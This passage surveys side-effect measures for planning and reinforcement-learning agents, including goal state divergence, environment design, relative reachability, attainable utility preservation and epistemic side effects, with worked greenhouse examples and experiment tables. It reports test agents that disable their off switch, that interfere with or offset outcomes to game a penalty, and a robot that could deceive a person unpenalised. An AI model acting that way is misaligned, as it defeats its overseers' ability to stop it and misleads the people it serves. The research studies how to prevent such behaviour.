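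Step 2 adds an initial phase to the lower-bound compilation, in which the planner chooses the changes, and leaves out the disagreement actions. The planner can then set all the markers only if the final states agree on every fluent. Any solution therefore proves that the lower bound is zero, so a slower, optimal planner is unnecessary. To exclude a failed design, the algorithm adds a conditional effect to the action that ends the design phase. If the planner has chosen the same changes again, the action deletes a fluent that the goal requires, and the attempt fails.

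Suppose the greenhouse designer can either remove the hose or tell the person about it by adding hose_available to the human model, and the limit on the upper bound is 0. The planner might try telling the person first. The lower bound falls to 0 because the robot and the person could choose the same tool, but the upper bound is 4 because they could also choose different ones, so the algorithm excludes this design. The planner then proposes removing the hose, which leaves the pail as the only tool in either model. Both bounds are 0, and the algorithm returns this design.

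Sikes claims that the algorithm is sound, so any design it returns meets both limits, and that it is complete and optimal, so it finds a smallest such design whenever one exists. Soundness follows from the correctness of the compilations. Completeness also requires a planner that finds a solution whenever there is one and recognises when there is none. Each budget allows only finitely many designs and the algorithm never repeats one, so it cannot search within one budget forever. However, a planner with a time limit may give up on a solvable problem, so the algorithm could miss a small design and return a larger one.

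The algorithm stops when the budget reaches the number of fluents, on the assumption that a smallest design never needs more changes than that. This is true if each change applies to both initial states at once. If the designer changes them separately, there are twice as many possible changes as fluents, and a problem with three fluents could require four changes, two in each model. Doubling the cap fixes this. The designer should also check the original environment first, because the search only covers designs with at least one change.

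An appendix to the thesis relaxes the restrictions. To allow a lower bound of up to $\ell$, Sikes puts the disagreement actions back and gives the planner $\ell$ tokens, one of which it must spend on each disagreement. To let the designer alter actions, she adds a fluent $d$ that records whether the designer has made a particular change. If the change adds a precondition $p$ to an action, the compiled action requires

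$$\neg d \lor p$$

so $p$ matters only once the change is in place. A lock on the hose tap would work like this, with $p$ meaning that the tap is unlocked.

A robot usually has more than one job, and an environment designed for one may be bad for another. If the robot also washes the floor, taking away the hose could make that impossible. Sikes and colleagues suggest computing the bounds for every task and limiting either their average or their worst value. Limiting the worst value seems better for safety, since the average can be low even when one task has a very high bound.

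### A design can remove the surprise and leave the fire

The two designs in the example look equally good by the lower bound alone. The table compares them with two others that cover the lamps, which removes lamps_broken and fire from the effects of the hose action.

| Design | Lower bound | Upper bound | Divergence if both plans are optimal | Does the optimal plan start a fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
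| No change | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Remove the hose | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tell the person about the hose | 0 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Cover the lamps | 1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Cover the lamps and tell the person | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |

Telling the person about the hose doesn't change what the robot does. Its optimal plan still uses the hose, and the greenhouse still burns. But the divergence falls from 5 to 0, because goal state divergence measures surprise rather than harm. The person's only false belief was that there was no hose. Now they expect the robot to use it, and since they know what the hose action does, they expect the fire as well. Covering the lamps prevents any plan from starting a fire, but the divergence is 3 if the robot uses the hose. The algorithm would reject this design because the lower bound isn't zero.

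If the limit on the upper bound is 4 instead of 0, removing the hose and telling the person each qualify with a single change, and the algorithm returns whichever the planner finds first. If removing the hose cost more, say because it was plumbed into the wall, a search that accounted for cost would always choose to tell the person. A limit of 0 would rule out telling the person, but few practical designs can meet it.

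A defender of the measure could reply that knowing about the hose is useful because it lets a person change the goal before the robot acts. Someone who foresees the fire will ask for watered plants and no fire, and the robot will use the pail. This is a good reply, and the formalism can represent it, because a design may alter the goal. If the human model includes the hose and the goal includes "no fire", the pail plan is the only one left in either model and both bounds are 0.

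But the search algorithm holds the goal fixed, so this benefit has no effect on which design it returns. The person also has to work out in time that the hose would start a fire, and somebody then has to ask whether they still want the same thing. Without that question, the design makes the fire predictable but does not prevent it.

The design problem also ignores the cost of the robot's plan. Removing the hose raises that cost from 1 to 3 each time the robot waters the plants, while covering the lamps and telling the person keeps it at 1 and prevents both the fire and the surprise. The algorithm still selects removing the hose because it takes one change instead of two. Two related methods do limit how much a design may inconvenience the agent.

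### Designing for goal recognition

In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) redesign environments so that an observer can recognize an agent's goal early. Their method has much in common with goal state divergence, which Keren developed with two others.

In the main example, airport officials want to know whether passengers are walking to the domestic or the international gates. Passengers enter a hall at one end and leave by one of two exits at the other, always taking a shortest route. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before turning left or right, and until then could be going to either exit. Keren and colleagues call this the worst case distinctiveness of the environment, the highest cost that an agent can run up before its goal becomes clear:

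$$WCD = \max_{\vec\pi \in \Pi^{nd}} c(\vec\pi)$$

where $\Pi^{nd}$ contains every partial path that an observer can't yet assign to a single goal. A single barrier in front of the entrance forces passengers to turn at once and lowers the value from 4 to 0. It lengthens nobody's walk, because each exit has several shortest routes and the barrier blocks only some of them.

Keren and colleagues can make this a formal requirement, accepting a design only if the agent can still reach every goal as efficiently as before. By that standard, a designer could cover the greenhouse lamps but couldn't take away the hose.

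As in the greenhouse, a design that relies on optimal behaviour can fail when behaviour is suboptimal. If passengers may take up to two extra steps, the worst case distinctiveness is 6 and the single barrier doesn't reduce it, but three barriers reduce it to 0. The single barrier is also not enough when there are no sensors around the entrance, because passengers can then take one step unseen. The officials need an extra camera to bring the worst case distinctiveness back to 0.

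Both methods define a worst case, compute it by compiling the question into classical planning, and search for a small set of changes that lowers it. They differ in what is uncertain. The airport officials don't know the passenger's goal, whereas the person in the greenhouse knows the robot's goal but is wrong about how the robot will achieve it. An environment can therefore be perfect for goal recognition and still surprise people. If the hose hangs by the door and the robot uses it only for watering, an observer knows the goal as soon as the robot touches the hose, but this doesn't prevent the greenhouse from burning.

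### Letting users reshape the environment

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) target harm directly and have the user redesign the environment. They point out that companies already adapt buildings to their robots. Amazon, for instance, covered warehouse skylights to reduce glare. In their own example, a robot pushes a box across a room by the quickest route and dirties a rug on the way, because its model contains nothing about rugs. The user can move the rug, remove it or cover it with a protective sheet, without changing the robot's software.

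The robot and the user know different things. The robot knows its task, while the user knows which effects are bad and how bad they are. They share a map of the environment and some sample runs of the robot's current policy. From these runs the user estimates the penalty $N$ for side effects. If it is above a tolerance that the user has set, the user picks the change $\omega$ with the highest value of

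$$U(\omega) = \left(N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}\right) - C(\omega)$$

where $C(\omega)$ is the cost of the change, and $N_{\text{after}}$ assumes for the moment that the robot keeps its policy. The robot then replans in the changed environment. If it can't finish its task, or if the task now costs more than an agreed amount of slack allows, the user undoes the change and tries the next best one. The process ends when the penalty is tolerable, when the user has tried every change, or when no remaining change is worth its cost.

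Suppose the greenhouse hose's only side effect is flooding the floor, with a penalty of 10. Removing the hose costs 1 and laying a drain costs 2, so these changes have values of 9 and 8, and the user tries removing the hose first. The robot switches to the pail, which raises its cost from 1 to 3. If the slack is only 1, that increase is too large, so the user puts the hose back and lays the drain. The robot then uses the hose again, and the floor stays dry.

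The drain is what Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a policy-preserving change. It alters only features that the robot's model ignores, so the robot's policy stays the same and its performance can't suffer. They prove that their algorithm never makes side effects worse and never pushes the robot beyond its slack. They can't guarantee that it will bring the penalty below the user's tolerance, because every available change may be too weak or too expensive.

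They tested the method in simulation on box pushing and on driving over potholes. Box pushing had 24 possible changes to the environment. The user needed at most five sample runs to choose a change that avoided the side effects without affecting the robot's policy. Trying only three varied changes worked about as well as considering all 24 and halved the number of evaluations.

One alternative was for a person to veto individual actions. This achieved almost nothing unless the robot could generalise from the vetoes, because it often replaced a forbidden action with one that was just as bad. Changing the environment also helped when every route caused harm, as when a rug covers the entire floor. A single change can also help many agents. In the driving tests, with 10 to 300 vehicles, filling a pothole or lowering a speed limit helped every car that used the road, whereas vetoes required someone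 to supervise each car.

Sikes and colleagues object that environment shaping demands too much of the user. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had surveyed people about this using two scenarios, one with a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning and one with a self-driving car that gives its passengers a rough ride. They recruited 500 participants online, invited 300 of them to the main surveys and analysed 180 valid responses for each scenario.

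| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for bumps, 57% for hard braking |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may suffer if the problem persists | 34% | 43% |
| Willing to make the change | 74% (fit a protective sheet) | 93% (install a pothole sensor) |
| Of those, willing to pay for it | 64% (\$10) | 62% (\$50) |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that roughly 48% of all participants would pay for the sheet and 57% for the sensor. So the objection seems too strong for small, one-off changes, although people may be more willing to agree to such changes in a survey than to make them at home. The pothole sensor is also an odd example of changing the environment, since it is added to the car and limits the car's speed.

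A more serious limitation is that the survey described the side effects to the participants, so they only had to decide whether to do something about them. The greenhouse owner, however, doesn't know there is anything to prevent. Environment shaping partly solves this by showing the user sample runs. A run in which the robot reaches for the hose would at least show the owner that it can use one. But the user still has to recognise the danger from the run, and the method assumes that side effects are never safety-critical, so it isn't meant for fires. Goal state divergence isn't restricted in this way and doesn't rely on anyone spotting the danger, but it requires an accurate model of what the person believes.

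## Measures that use a different reference state

A fire in the achieved state is a side effect of the robot's plan only if the greenhouse wasn't burning before and wouldn't have caught fire anyway. Any measure of side effects therefore has to compare the achieved state with a reference state. Goal state divergence uses the expected state, so computing it requires a model of what the person believes. Other measures don't need this model because they use the initial state, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

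In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separate two choices in designing a side-effect measure, the reference state (which they call the baseline) and the formula for how far the current state is from it (the deviation measure). The separation is useful because a bad reference state and a bad formula lead an agent to misbehave in different ways.

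### Counting changes from the initial state

Klassen and colleagues define a fluent side effect as a fluent whose value the plan changes although the goal didn't ask for the change. With $\mathcal{I}$ for the agent's initial state, $\mathcal{G}$ for the goal specification and $T^R(\pi)$ for the achieved state, the fluent side effects of a plan $\pi$ are

$$FSE(\pi) = \bigl(\mathcal{I} \,\Delta\, T^R(\pi)\bigr) \setminus \mathcal{G}$$

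A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer of them.

| Agent's plan | Cost | Fluent side effects | Size of the goal state divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the pail | 3 | 1 (pail_used) | 1 |
| Use both tools | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Use the hose | 1 | 3 (hose_used, lamps_broken, fire) | 5 |

In the greenhouse, the pail plan does best on both measures, but the measures rank the other two plans differently. Using the hose and then watering the burning plants with the pail gives a lower divergence than using the hose alone, but adds a fluent side effect. Fluent side effects also don't depend on anyone's beliefs. If someone tells the person about the hose, the hose plan's divergence falls to 0, but the plan still has all three of its fluent side effects.

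Klassen and colleagues find fluent-preserving plans with a compilation much like the one for the divergence bounds. Once the plan has achieved the goal, the planner must check off every fluent outside the goal. Checking off a fluent costs 0 if it has kept its initial value and 1 if it has changed. The original actions all cost 0 in the compilation, so the planner would choose the pail even if using it cost 1,000 in the original problem.

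The two measures coincide when a person is right about the initial state and expects the robot to change only what they asked for. That person's expected state is $\mathcal{I} \cup \mathcal{G}$, and the divergence from it is exactly the set of fluent side effects. But people often expect more than they ask for, and then the measures can conflict.

Suppose the greenhouse has no hose, and the robot can fill the pail with plain or fertilised water. The person asks only for watered plants but expects the robot to use fertilised water, perhaps because the previous robot always did. Using plain water changes one fluent that the goal didn't mention, pail_used, and has a divergence of 1 because the person expected the plants to be fertilised. Using fertilised water changes two such fluents, pail_used and fertilised, but has a divergence of 0. A robot that minimises change therefore uses plain water,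 while one that minimises divergence uses fertilised water.

Neither measure is right in every case. If the person was relying on the fertiliser, plain water leaves the plants underfed. If the plants are seedlings that fertiliser would damage and the person doesn't know this, plain water is safer. Minimising change makes sense when the present state is good and the person's expectations are unreliable, and minimising surprise makes sense when the person has thought about the outcome but hasn't described all of it.

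### What other agents can still do

Fluent side effects may be good, bad or trivial, but counting them gives a used pail the same weight as a fire. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a domain expert could give more weight to some changes, such as breaking a vase. They also propose two measures that don't require judging individual fluents, because both are based on what other agents can still do after the plan.

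A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have achieved some goal from the initial state but can't achieve it from the achieved state. Let $H$ be a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal $g$ and an agent $i$ that might pursue it, and let $w$ give each pair a weight. The score of a plan is

$$\sum_{\langle g, i\rangle \in H} w(g,i)\cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,i \text{ cannot achieve } g \text{ from } T^R(\pi)\,\bigr]$$

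where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The list includes only goals that were achievable at the start, so the reference state is still the initial state. The comparison is between the options available in the two states instead of their fluents.

A plan has a policy side effect if another agent's policy would have reached its goal from the initial state but no longer does after the plan is carried out. The agent might still be able to reach the goal by replanning. Every goal side effect is therefore also a policy side effect for any policy that would have worked, but a plan can have policy side effects without goal side effects.

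In Klassen and colleagues' Canadian wildlife domain, a truck that leaks oil has to reach a factory on a grid. Animals can't enter any cell the truck has contaminated, but the truck can clean up to three cells. The beaver may want to reach the tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to reach the fountain.

| | Truck drives straight to the factory | Truck takes another route and cleans three cells |
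|---|---|---|
| Beaver reaches the tree | Impossible | Possible as planned |
| Beaver reaches the wood | Impossible | Impossible |
| Raccoon reaches the fountain | Impossible | Possible, but not by its planned route |
| Goal side effects, with weights of 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Policy side effects, with weights of 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the greenhouse example, these measures partly separate trivial changes from serious ones. A fire prevents anyone from picking the tomatoes, selling the seedlings or working in the greenhouse, while a used pail prevents almost nothing. The measures capture this difference only if such goals are on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent protecting the listed goals could do more damage to unlisted ones. They also note that someone could use the same technique to restrict others on purpose.

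If the weight $w(g,i)$ is the probability that the next agent to act will be $i$ with goal $g$, the score is the probability that the plan will have made that agent's goal impossible. The weights could instead express how important it is to keep an option open, even if nobody is likely to use it. In either case, the method considers only the next goal and assumes that the other agents wait until the first has finished. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) apply a related idea to reinforcement learning by adding a reward that depends on the future returns other agents can expect.

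### Interference and offsetting

In classical planning, only the agent changes the world. Without that assumption, the initial state is a dangerous reference state. Suppose the person picks tomatoes while the robot is watering. The tomatoes were on the plants when the robot started, so if it minimised change from the initial state, it would have a reason to keep the person away from them.

Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference and test for it in a grid world that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Nobody can restore eaten sushi, so an agent that compares the world with its initial state can lower its penalty by removing the dish before the customer eats it.

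One fix is to compare the current state with the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. In classical planning, this inaction state is the initial state, so the two reference states are the same in the greenhouse example.

Using inaction as the reference state causes a different problem, called offsetting. In another test world, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase survives. The agent therefore scores highest if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

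A planning goal is harder to cheat in this way because it must still hold when the plan ends, but a plan can undo the goal's good consequences. Suppose the plants would die without water. A robot that minimised every difference from the inaction state could water them and then kill them by some other means, since the goal requires only that they have been watered.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a third reference state, stepwise inaction. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step only. It receives a penalty once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would be a new deviation with its own penalty. This removes the incentive to offset without bringing back the incentive to interfere.

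However, a comparison over a single step misses harm that comes later. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized. Both papers therefore add inaction rollouts. The agent simulates acting now and then doing nothing, and compares the result with that of doing nothing from now on.

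*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that rollouts don't fix. An agent has to open its front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for breaking the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the reference state now includes the broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't lower the penalty.

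They conclude that the comparison should run from the start after all, because stepwise inaction removes the incentive for desirable offsetting, such as closing the door, along with the undesirable kind. To stop the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, they suggest rewarding it in every state where the vase is intact, not for the act of removing the vase. This seems better because a person has to describe the task anyway, and these measures are supposed to make it unnecessary to describe everything the agent shouldn't do.

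Doing nothing can also be a poor reference. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues give this example in the 2018 paper. They suggest following the road as a better default, but say such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

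### Relative reachability

Once there is a reference state $s'_t$, the agent needs a formula for its distance from the current state $s_t$. Krakovna and colleagues subtract this distance from the reward, so at each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They use a penalty and not a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. The small saving from walking through a vase cannot, if $\beta$ is well chosen.

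Their distances are based on reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

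A simple penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the reference state. But any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one test world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and no push lets it restore the starting position. With this penalty, the agent took the shortest route and left the box stuck in a corner, although a slightly longer route would have kept the box movable.

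Relative reachability replaces this with the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} \max\bigl(0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\bigr)$$

where $y$ runs over all $K$ possible states.

Pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, so it has a higher penalty.

The measure becomes less sensitive to further damage as damage accumulates. Suppose a room contains $m$ vases, the agent can break any of them but mend none, and $\gamma_r$ is 1. There are $2^m$ combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking two gives 3/4, and breaking three gives 7/8. After ten broken vases, the eleventh adds only about 0.0005, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people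 value them, perhaps using human feedback. This would help with a few precious vases, but it would again require knowing what people care about.

The exact calculation also needs the reachability of every state from every other. The greenhouse's 128 states give 16,384 pairs, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form isn't tractable for anything more complex than a grid world.

The researchers tried each deviation measure with each reference state. With relative reachability, the agent took the sushi when the reference was the initial state, and usually put the vase back when the reference was inaction from the start. When the reference was stepwise inaction, it behaved well in the sushi, vase and box worlds. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers chose $\beta$ separately for each world and penalty, using a score of the agent's true performance that the agent couldn't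 see. Someone using a penalty to avoid unforeseen side effects would have no such score.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's options by how much reward it could still collect on other tasks. They observe that tasks are connected. For example, breaking an expensive machine in a factory interferes with every objective that involves the machine, and the objective the designers should have specified may well be one of these. An agent that stays able to pursue many objectives will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one.

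The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. The Q-value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the largest total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect under $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

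and the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(s)$ is its scale.

Dividing by the scale prevents the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result.

Suppose the greenhouse robot has two auxiliary rewards, one for harvesting tomatoes and one for moving pots, and could collect 10 from each if it did nothing now. Using the hose reduces the first amount to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is 10 and the scale is 20. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default value in the experiments, the robot's reward for using the hose falls by $0.67 \times 10/20$, or about 0.34. Its reward for using the pail doesn't fall if the pail changes neither amount. The robot then prefers the pail unless, before the penalty, using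 the hose earns over 0.34 more reward.

The designer has to choose $\lambda$ carefully. In the test worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so finishing the task was worth $1 - \lambda$, and the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

The experiments used random auxiliary rewards unrelated to the side effects, and as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect. This supports the claim that tasks are connected, at least in small grid worlds, where one wrong move can make a large share of possible states unreachable.

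The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more capable agent might be more useful. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an off switch. An agent about to be switched off would become better able to collect every auxiliary reward if it disabled the switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

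Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five grid worlds. The worlds tested whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Reference state | What it penalises | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
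| Same, with losses only | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Off switch |
| Same, with inaction | Inaction from the start | Gains and losses | Vase |
| Same, with the initial state | Initial state | Gains and losses | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | Inaction from the start | Losses | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Crate, person, off switch |

The results fit the explanation of interference and offsetting well. Only the version that used the initial state as its reference blocked the pallet, which is interference. Both versions that used inaction from the start put the vase back, which is offsetting. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their reference state and penalized gains, so the comparison is better evidence about those two choices than about the difference between reachable states and attainable rewards.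 The successful version also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch because it compared only one step. It could still have waited at that step and disabled the switch later, so the measured penalty was 1. A comparison with being switched off would have given a penalty of 250.

Both measures protect the agent's own options, which may differ from everyone else's. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still use the object, but shorter agents can't reach it. This would count as a goal side effect if the shorter agents' goals were on the list.

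In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced the original method's Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The original method offers no principled way to set $\lambda$, so they made it rise or fall automatically according to how often the agent causes harm.

### Future tasks

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects at all. Someone may want the agent to do another task in the same environment later, and a broken vase can't hold flowers. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

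$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\bigr]$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, which is to reach some goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach that goal from state $s$. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that.

This version has no reference state, and it causes interference. If the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do any future task that involves the sushi, so it takes the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive by removing the reward for the current task. The incentive exists if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy, which is usually to do nothing. In their smallest example, doing nothing moves the world permanently from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$. The agent has an incentive to prevent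 this if $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two equally likely tasks, $F(0)$ is 0.5 and $(1-\gamma)F(1)$ is 0.005, so the agent would interfere unless the task in $x_1$ were about a hundred times more likely than the task in $x_0$.

The repair is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start and is now in state $s'_T$. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only once both have reached its goal:

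$$V_i^*(s_T,s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\bigr]$$

The sushi is gone in the second agent's world, so the second agent can never complete a task involving it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when each action has only one possible outcome, comparing the real agent with the second one removes every interference incentive. The comparison then also gives the real agent the same incentives as relative reachability does when its reference state comes from doing nothing from the start.

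The proof doesn't extend to chance events. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it has to know what would have happened on this occasion, not just the average. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how an agent could do this in the real world.

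They tested the method in the sushi and box worlds, in a world with a vase on the shortest path, and in puzzles where an agent collects coins and may trap boxes on the way. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
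| Future tasks, no reference state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, inaction as reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method was flawless but ran out of memory at three boxes. The approximation could handle three boxes but still trapped about one per episode. This was typical of such research between 2018 and 2020. Exact calculations gave clear results about incentives in worlds of a few dozen squares, but practical approximations were less reliable.

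### Changes to what people know

All of these measures concern physical changes. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) points out that an agent can also change what others know or believe without being asked to. It can create a false belief, for example by secretly moving something. It can cause ignorance, as when a robot clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and no longer knows where they are. Even a true belief can do harm. In one example, set during a pandemic, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed. His virtual assistant corrects him, so he goes there and catches the disease.

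False beliefs connect epistemic side effects to goal state divergence. If the person never checks the greenhouse after the robot finishes, they will keep believing it is in the expected state, and the divergence is exactly the set of fluents they are wrong about. Not all of these errors are epistemic side effects, because the person was already wrong about hose_available before the robot acted. In Bob's case, the assistant causes epistemic side effects but changes no physical fluent, so it has no fluent side effects unless the model includes fluents for what Bob believes.

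Klassen and colleagues extend their earlier method for reinforcement learning. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}\,[V(h,s)]$$

where $s$ is the final state, $h$ is everything the person has observed, and $V(h,s)$ is the total reward the person can then expect. The robot doesn't know exactly what the person wants or how they will behave, so it averages over a distribution $P$ of possible value functions. In this basic form the method has no reference state, and the robot also earns reward for helping. To make the robot only avoid harm, one can cap the extra reward at the value of the initial state.

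The method was tested in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal, and then a simulated person comes in to do a task. The person can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. The table gives the reward the person lost because of the robot's behaviour.

| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
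| Person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Can't finish the task | 0 | 0 |
| Robot's shortest route knocks over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Open cupboard reveals food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The second robot moved everything to the cupboard that was easiest to reach, but this didn't help because the person couldn't see inside. The third robot took four extra steps to put each item back where the person would look for it.

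These experiments don't show that a robot needs to reason about beliefs. In all five situations, the best behaviour was to leave things as they were, with the items in their old places, the sign standing and the cupboard closed. A robot that minimised fluent side effects would presumably have done the same. In a better test, restoring the initial state would mislead someone, for instance because they had asked a colleague to move the dishes and now expected to find them elsewhere.

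Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method discourages a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected reward, so a robot could otherwise deceive someone without penalty. The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand, and they suggest that a robot might learn them from behaviour instead. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns more broadly that AI agents could manipulate individuals and make human review of their work obsolete, but such harms are far harder than a misplaced dish to express as a penalty.

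### The measures compared

All the measures below require a model of the agent's environment or enough experience to learn one, so the table lists only what else each measure needs.

| Measure | Reference state | Knowledge required | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state divergence | Expected state | What the person believes about the agent and its surroundings | Ignores harm that the person expects |
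| Fluent side effects | Initial state | None beyond the fluents and the goal | Counts useful changes as side effects, and causes interference if others also change the world |
| Goal side effects | Initial state, compared by what others can achieve | Other agents' possible goals and abilities | Ignores goals that nobody listed |
| Policy side effects | Initial state, compared by whether others' plans still work | Other agents' possible goals and plans | Counts a blocked route even when an equally good one remains |
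| Relative reachability | Inaction, from the start or stepwise | What happens if the agent does nothing, and which states it can reach from which | Offsetting if the comparison runs from the start |
| Attainable utility preservation | Stepwise inaction | What happens if the agent does nothing, and a set of auxiliary rewards | No incentive to prevent delayed harm that has become the default |
| Future tasks | Inaction from the start | A default policy and the probabilities of future tasks | Offsetting if the reward is for an act and not for a state |
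| Epistemic side effects, by expected reward | None, or the initial state as a cap | What the person can observe, may want and will probably do | Ignores false beliefs that don't lower the person's reward |

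## What experiments on planning benchmarks show

Sikes and colleagues tested their search for designs on problems from five domains in the 2000 and 2002 International Planning Competitions, where different planners attempt the same problems.

| Domain | The agent's task | Something a typical goal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | A robot arm restacks blocks on a table | Where the blocks that the goal doesn't mention end up |
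| Depot | Trucks carry crates, and hoists stack them on pallets | Where the trucks end up |
| Elevator | Lifts take passengers to their floors | Which floor a lift stops at last |
| Logistics | Trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages within and between cities | Where the vehicles end up |
| Zenotravel | Planes fly passengers to their destinations, fast or slowly | How much fuel remains |

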